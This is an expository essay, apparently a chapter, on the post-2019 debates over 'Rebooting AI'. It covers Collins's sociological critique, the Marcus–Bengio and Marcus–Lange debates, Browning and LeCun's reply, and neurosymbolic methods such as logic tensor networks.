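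Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, distinguishes criticism that tries to change minds within a field from criticism that tries to win over an audience, and counts Marcus and Davis among the productive insiders. Cho's advice to his colleagues suggests that he, one of the insiders they hoped to persuade, felt he had little to learn from them.

Collins is mainly interested in what he calls repair. He is 69 inches tall, which a calculator converts to 175.26 centimetres. That is too precise, because a person's height changes with every breath, so he says "175" without noticing that he has corrected the machine. People do the same for one another when they make sense of mumbled or unfinished sentences. Collins argued that the AI of 2020 relied on people to repair its output but could not repair theirs, because it didn't belong to their society.

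Collins therefore thought Marcus and Davis had looked for common sense in the wrong place. They treat it as something in an individual's mind, but societies, and groups within a society, see the world differently. He expected a machine built on a deep foundation of Western science and manners to work better in Western settings but still fail unpredictably elsewhere. Each added rule would be a "Band-aid". He wanted a shallow foundation, such as the ability to recognise basic shapes and patterns, with the machine learning nearly everything else from the society around it.

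Marcus and Davis say that a machine with deep understanding could learn as a child does. Collins compared this to praising "motherhood and apple pie", because they don't explain how a machine could be part of a family or a school in the way a child is.

Collins's objection is stronger for some kinds of common sense than for others. Infants expect objects to follow continuous paths before their culture can have taught them much, so building in that expectation would not be especially Western. But what counts as a tidy living room varies even between neighbours, and a household robot with a built-in standard would annoy many of them. Language models have since developed more as Collins recommended. Their engineers built in very little about the world, and the models learned manners and customs from what people wrote.

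### What counts as understanding?

In the autumn of 2019, machine-learning researchers argued on Twitter about what it means for a machine to understand. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning at Oregon State University, wrote an essay on the question and discussed it on a podcast that November. According to the summary of the episode, TWIML's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019), he counts even very narrow cases as understanding.

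By that standard, Siri understands a request to switch off the lights if it switches them off, but it doesn't understand a request for a restaurant that isn't McDonald's. Marcus and Davis would say it understands neither request, because it has no cognitive model of the room or the restaurant.

This disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", but it affects what researchers should do next. If understanding comes in small pieces, engineers can keep adding them, but if it requires a cognitive model, a machine might master thousands of requests and still lack one. Anyone can test for understanding in Dietterich's sense by making requests, though a machine can easily get too much credit this way. For example, Google Translate would have seemed to understand the sentence about the electrician until someone left off the full stop.

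### The debate with Yoshua Bengio

By then, Marcus had been arguing with deep-learning researchers on Twitter for most of a year. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the company DeepLearning.AI, traces the feud to December 2018, when Marcus accused the researchers of an "imperialist" attitude.

One of the arguments was about OpenAI's announcement in October 2019 that a robot hand had solved a Rubik's Cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, but Marcus pointed out that a symbolic program called Kociemba's algorithm had worked out which faces to turn. Others replied that a network could have learned to do that too. Marcus later complained that OpenAI's paper used "neural" 13 times and never used "symbolic" or "hybrid".

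On 23 December, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio for two hours at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Marcus's suggested reading included the chapter of *Rebooting AI* on why computers can't read, according to the organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*.

The two men agreed on a good deal. Bengio had recently written that machine-learning methods seemed weak at generalising beyond their training data, which is one of the book's main criticisms. He wanted deep learning to acquire what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate, like working through a mathematical problem. Kahneman's System 1 is fast and automatic, like zipping up a jacket.

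Marcus and Bengio disagreed about how to build AI that can reason. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) quotes Marcus as saying that it was "unrealistic" to expect "a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning". Bengio held that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

After the debate, Bengio said he was betting on networks that could do something like symbolic computation, but in a very different way from classical AI. He expected them to have human limitations, such as handling only a few levels of nesting. In return, they could learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid classical AI's long searches through possible chains of reasoning, which had been a serious problem for Cyc.

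Bengio also wanted to build general assumptions into networks. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he wrote with Anirudh Goyal, proposes several, including that the concepts people reason with consciously are mostly ones they can put into words. A network designed around such assumptions should learn faster and might combine familiar concepts in new ways more reliably.

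Their programmes therefore had much the same aim but different methods:

| | Marcus | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| What networks lacked | Reasoning, a grasp of causes, reliable generalisation to unfamiliar cases | Much the same |
| What to build in | Symbols and variables, with knowledge of time, space and objects | General assumptions about how concepts work |
| What would do the reasoning | Symbolic machinery combined with networks | Networks |

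Marcus and Bengio each made some concessions. Marcus wrote that he was "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's ideas for learning about causes and dividing networks into modules, but doubted they would be enough. Bengio talked about passing variables by name, a technique from early programming languages in which one part of a program gives another a variable's name instead of its current value. Marcus took this as a sign that the two camps were drawing closer.

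Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that the two men's differences emerged when they turned to terminology and history. By New Year's Day, they had published five more statements between them, several about what "deep learning" means. The definitions mattered because they could decide the winner in advance: no success could count against deep learning if it included anything Bengio might add to a network, and Marcus couldn't lose if every system that handles variables counted as a hybrid.

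### The debate with Danny Lange

Marcus's debate with Danny Lange of Unity three months later was less conciliatory because Lange rejected hybrid systems outright. Much of it was about whether more data could correct a neural network's mistakes.

In MIT Technology Review, Marcus described a DeepMind program that had learned to play the video game Breakout better than people. When the robotics company Vicarious moved the paddle by a few pixels, "the whole thing fell apart". He concluded that the program had no concept of a paddle or a ball.

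Lange answered that deep learning had so far worked with limited data and computing power, and that simulation could supply data the real world didn't. If nine in ten of the pedestrians in a driverless car's training data are adults, engineers can simulate equal numbers of adults and children so that the car learns to avoid both. He thought computer-vision programs were easy to fool because they had trained on only 10 or 20 million images.

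Marcus doubted that engineers would think of everything they needed to simulate. A vision program had mistaken a baseball covered in foam for an espresso, and nobody would have thought to simulate foamy baseballs. He also thought simulated data would do little about bias in loans or job interviews, which has historical causes.

Later experiments partly support Lange. Li and Webb's small networks learned abstract rules once their training data were varied enough. But Marcus's objection still applies to driverless cars, which keep encountering situations their engineers didn't prepare them for.

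Lange granted that deep learning was not necessarily a "silver bullet". Marcus acknowledged that people had to write too much of classical AI by hand, and said that even combining it with deep learning might not be enough. The failure of a hybrid system therefore wouldn't refute him.

### LeCun on hurdles and walls

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed an earlier defence of hybrids by Marcus as "mostly wrong" in 2018. He answered more fully in 2022 in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning that mentions *Rebooting AI* by name. Browning and LeCun accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. In arithmetic, for example, a machine has to apply the right rules in the right order, because (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they deny that engineers must build this ability in.

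They argue that people may have invented symbols for communication and then learned to think with them. If so, a network could learn to use symbols from examples too. They also think a hand-built symbolic module would keep the machine from finding cleverer solutions than its programmers could devise.

Another objection is that a network is hard to train with a symbolic module that gives only yes or no answers. Adjusting the network's connections slightly usually doesn't change the answer, so the result doesn't show which adjustments would improve the network. This is a real difficulty, but the concept learner had already avoided it in 2019 by using probabilities.

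Browning and LeCun also argued that critics had been declaring problems insurmountable since the 1960s, and that researchers had overcome each one. Image generators still made mistakes in 2022. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Browning and LeCun thought Marcus was mistaking a solvable problem for an insurmountable one.

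In his reply in Noema, Marcus called the essay a "monumental concession". In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written that the field needed to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, but LeCun now wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed symbol manipulation was necessary. Marcus also called the essay's appeal to history a weak argument, since past success doesn't guarantee that the next problem will be solved.

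Marcus also complained that they had misrepresented him. He had never ruled out that machines could learn to manipulate symbols, and had said in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001 that the question was open. But the chapter on reading in *Rebooting AI* is less careful to leave that question open.

LeCun had accepted that symbols matter, and he and Browning agreed with Marcus that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up". The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a network can learn to manipulate symbols. The mechanisms that Yang and colleagues later found in Llama favour Browning and LeCun's view that it can.

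### Neurosymbolic research

Researchers already building hybrid systems welcomed the publicity. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, begin with the debate between Marcus and Bengio and quote Marcus at length on the need for systems that manipulate abstract knowledge. Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, write that the debate and a 2020 discussion among Kahneman, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun gave hybrid research "renewed importance".

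It is hard to tell how much the book contributed to the revival of hybrid research. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb had already been working on hybrid systems for two decades. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* credits the debate with spurring a dramatic increase in hybrid research, but gives equal credit to the success of deep learning, which had made the limitations of deep learning clearer. Researchers who work on hybrids also stand to benefit from reporting a revival in their field.

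Many of these researchers connected their work with Kahneman's two systems, comparing neural networks to System 1 and symbols to System 2. Kahneman had said in early 2020 that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. By the end of that year, he warned that the idea of two systems had been adopted "more than it should have been".

Researchers also used the word "hybrid" loosely. Wang and colleagues classify systems by how they combine neural networks with symbols, and their table includes GPT-3 because its inputs and outputs are words, though they add that, strictly speaking, it may not qualify.

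Other projects came closer to what Marcus and Davis wanted. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe logic tensor networks, in which engineers write knowledge as logical rules and train a network to respect them. Each statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and the network gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" but only 0.3 for "animal". One common formula for the truth of "if A, then B" is

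min(1, 1 − A + B)

which here gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. The training procedure adds the shortfall of 0.6 to the network's error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. If the score for "animal" rises to 0.9, the rule is fully satisfied and the penalty disappears. Because the penalty changes gradually, the network can learn from the rule as it would from an example.

People still have to write the rules, as they did for Cyc. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also acknowledge that tight integration isn't always practical. They suggest using an ordinary program for symbolic operations that networks are known to do badly, such as finding which values make two logical expressions match.
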